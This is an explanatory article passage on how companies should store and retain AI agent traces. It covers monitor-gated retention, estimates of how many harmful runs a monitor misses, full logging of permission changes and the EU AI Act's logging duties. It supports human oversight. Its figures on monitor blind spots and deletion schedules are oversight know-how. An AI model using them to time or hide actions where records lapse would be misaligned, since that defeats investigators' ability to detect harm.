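Random sampling works badly for rare harm. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, ten of them harmful, and reviews a random 5%. It will review an average of 0.5 harmful runs a day, and there is a 60% chance that it will review none on a given day (0.95¹⁰).

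A better method is to decide what to keep after the run has finished. The company stores the full trace until a monitor has read it, then keeps it if the monitor flagged the run. Otherwise, it keeps only a short record of the task, the tool calls and the result. With the tuned gate, the company would keep about 597 full traces a day instead of 10,000.

The company should also keep a random sample of the unflagged traces, because otherwise it deletes the evidence of everything its monitor missed. The tuned gate would miss about 2.7 harmful runs a day. A careful reader would find about one of these a week in a 5% sample of the unflagged runs, enough to show over a few months what kind of harm the monitor overlooks.

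Even so, the company would lose most of the missed cases for good. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later by searching old transcripts. If it had kept only the traces its monitors flagged at the time, it would probably have had nothing to search. Text is cheap to store, so saving space is a poor reason to delete it early. Privacy is a better reason, and so is file size in the case of screenshots.

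Permission changes are a bad fit for any kind of sampling. They are so rare that sampling saves almost nothing. A company with 1,000 agents and two changes per agent a year records five or six changes a day, or about three kilobytes. Each change may also matter for months. If the log omits the change that raised an agent's refund limit, every later refund under the new limit looks normal.

Many permission changes also happen outside any run. The retailer's administrator raised support-agent-07's limit more than two hours before the run with the $640 refund began. A system that keeps or discards records run by run has no rule for the administrator's change. If it sampled 5% of permission changes and 5% of runs independently, it would keep both the change and the refund run in only one of 400 such cases on average.

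Task assignments need complete records for a similar reason, since one missing record breaks the delegation chain.

### How long to keep the records

The EU AI Act will require logs for some agents, but later than companies had expected. *Article 12* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review explains that the deadline for stand-alone systems had been 2 August 2026, but a law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it.

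The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It probably covers an agent that scores job applicants' CVs but not one that refunds a retailer's customers for late parcels, though the retailer may still want the same records for its own investigations.

Once the rules apply, companies that supply or use a high-risk system must keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. For companies that use these systems, *Article 26* allows exceptions under other laws, particularly those on personal data. The European Commission's summary of the same duties, also titled *Article 26*, adds that employers must inform affected workers and their representatives when they use such a system at work.

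It isn't yet clear how much of an agent's trace counts as a log. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how suppliers can comply. Until those standards are published, a company with a high-risk agent would be safest keeping all automatically generated logs for six months, unless data protection law requires it to delete something sooner.

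Six months is the minimum retention period, and datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats it as a baseline for a company's retention schedule. But EU data protection law generally doesn't let a company keep personal data longer than it needs to. A company that wants to keep conversations for two years in case it discovers an old incident would need a good reason for each kind of data.

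It helps to set a separate period for each kind of record. These would be reasonable starting points for the retailer, whose support agent is probably not high-risk:

| Record | How much to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Permission changes | All | Life of the agent, plus two years |
| Task assignments, without the customer's message | All | Two years |
| Short records of runs, with identifiers and hashes | All | One year |
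| Full traces of flagged runs | All | Until the case closes, and at least six months |
| Full traces of other runs | All at first, then a 5% sample | 90 days, then up to one year for the sample |
| Screenshots | Flagged runs and high-risk actions | 90 days, or until the case closes |

The 90-day limit would have been too short for an incident like Anthropic's January break-in. The short records would still show which tools the agent used and which accounts it affected, but probably not why it acted as it did. A company whose agents can do serious damage to outsiders has more reason to keep full traces longer, in an encrypted store that only investigators can open.

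A company that uses someone else's agent may not hold these records. The EU duty covers only logs under the company's control, so a supplier's contract should state which records the supplier keeps, how long it keeps them, and how quickly the company's SOC can get them.
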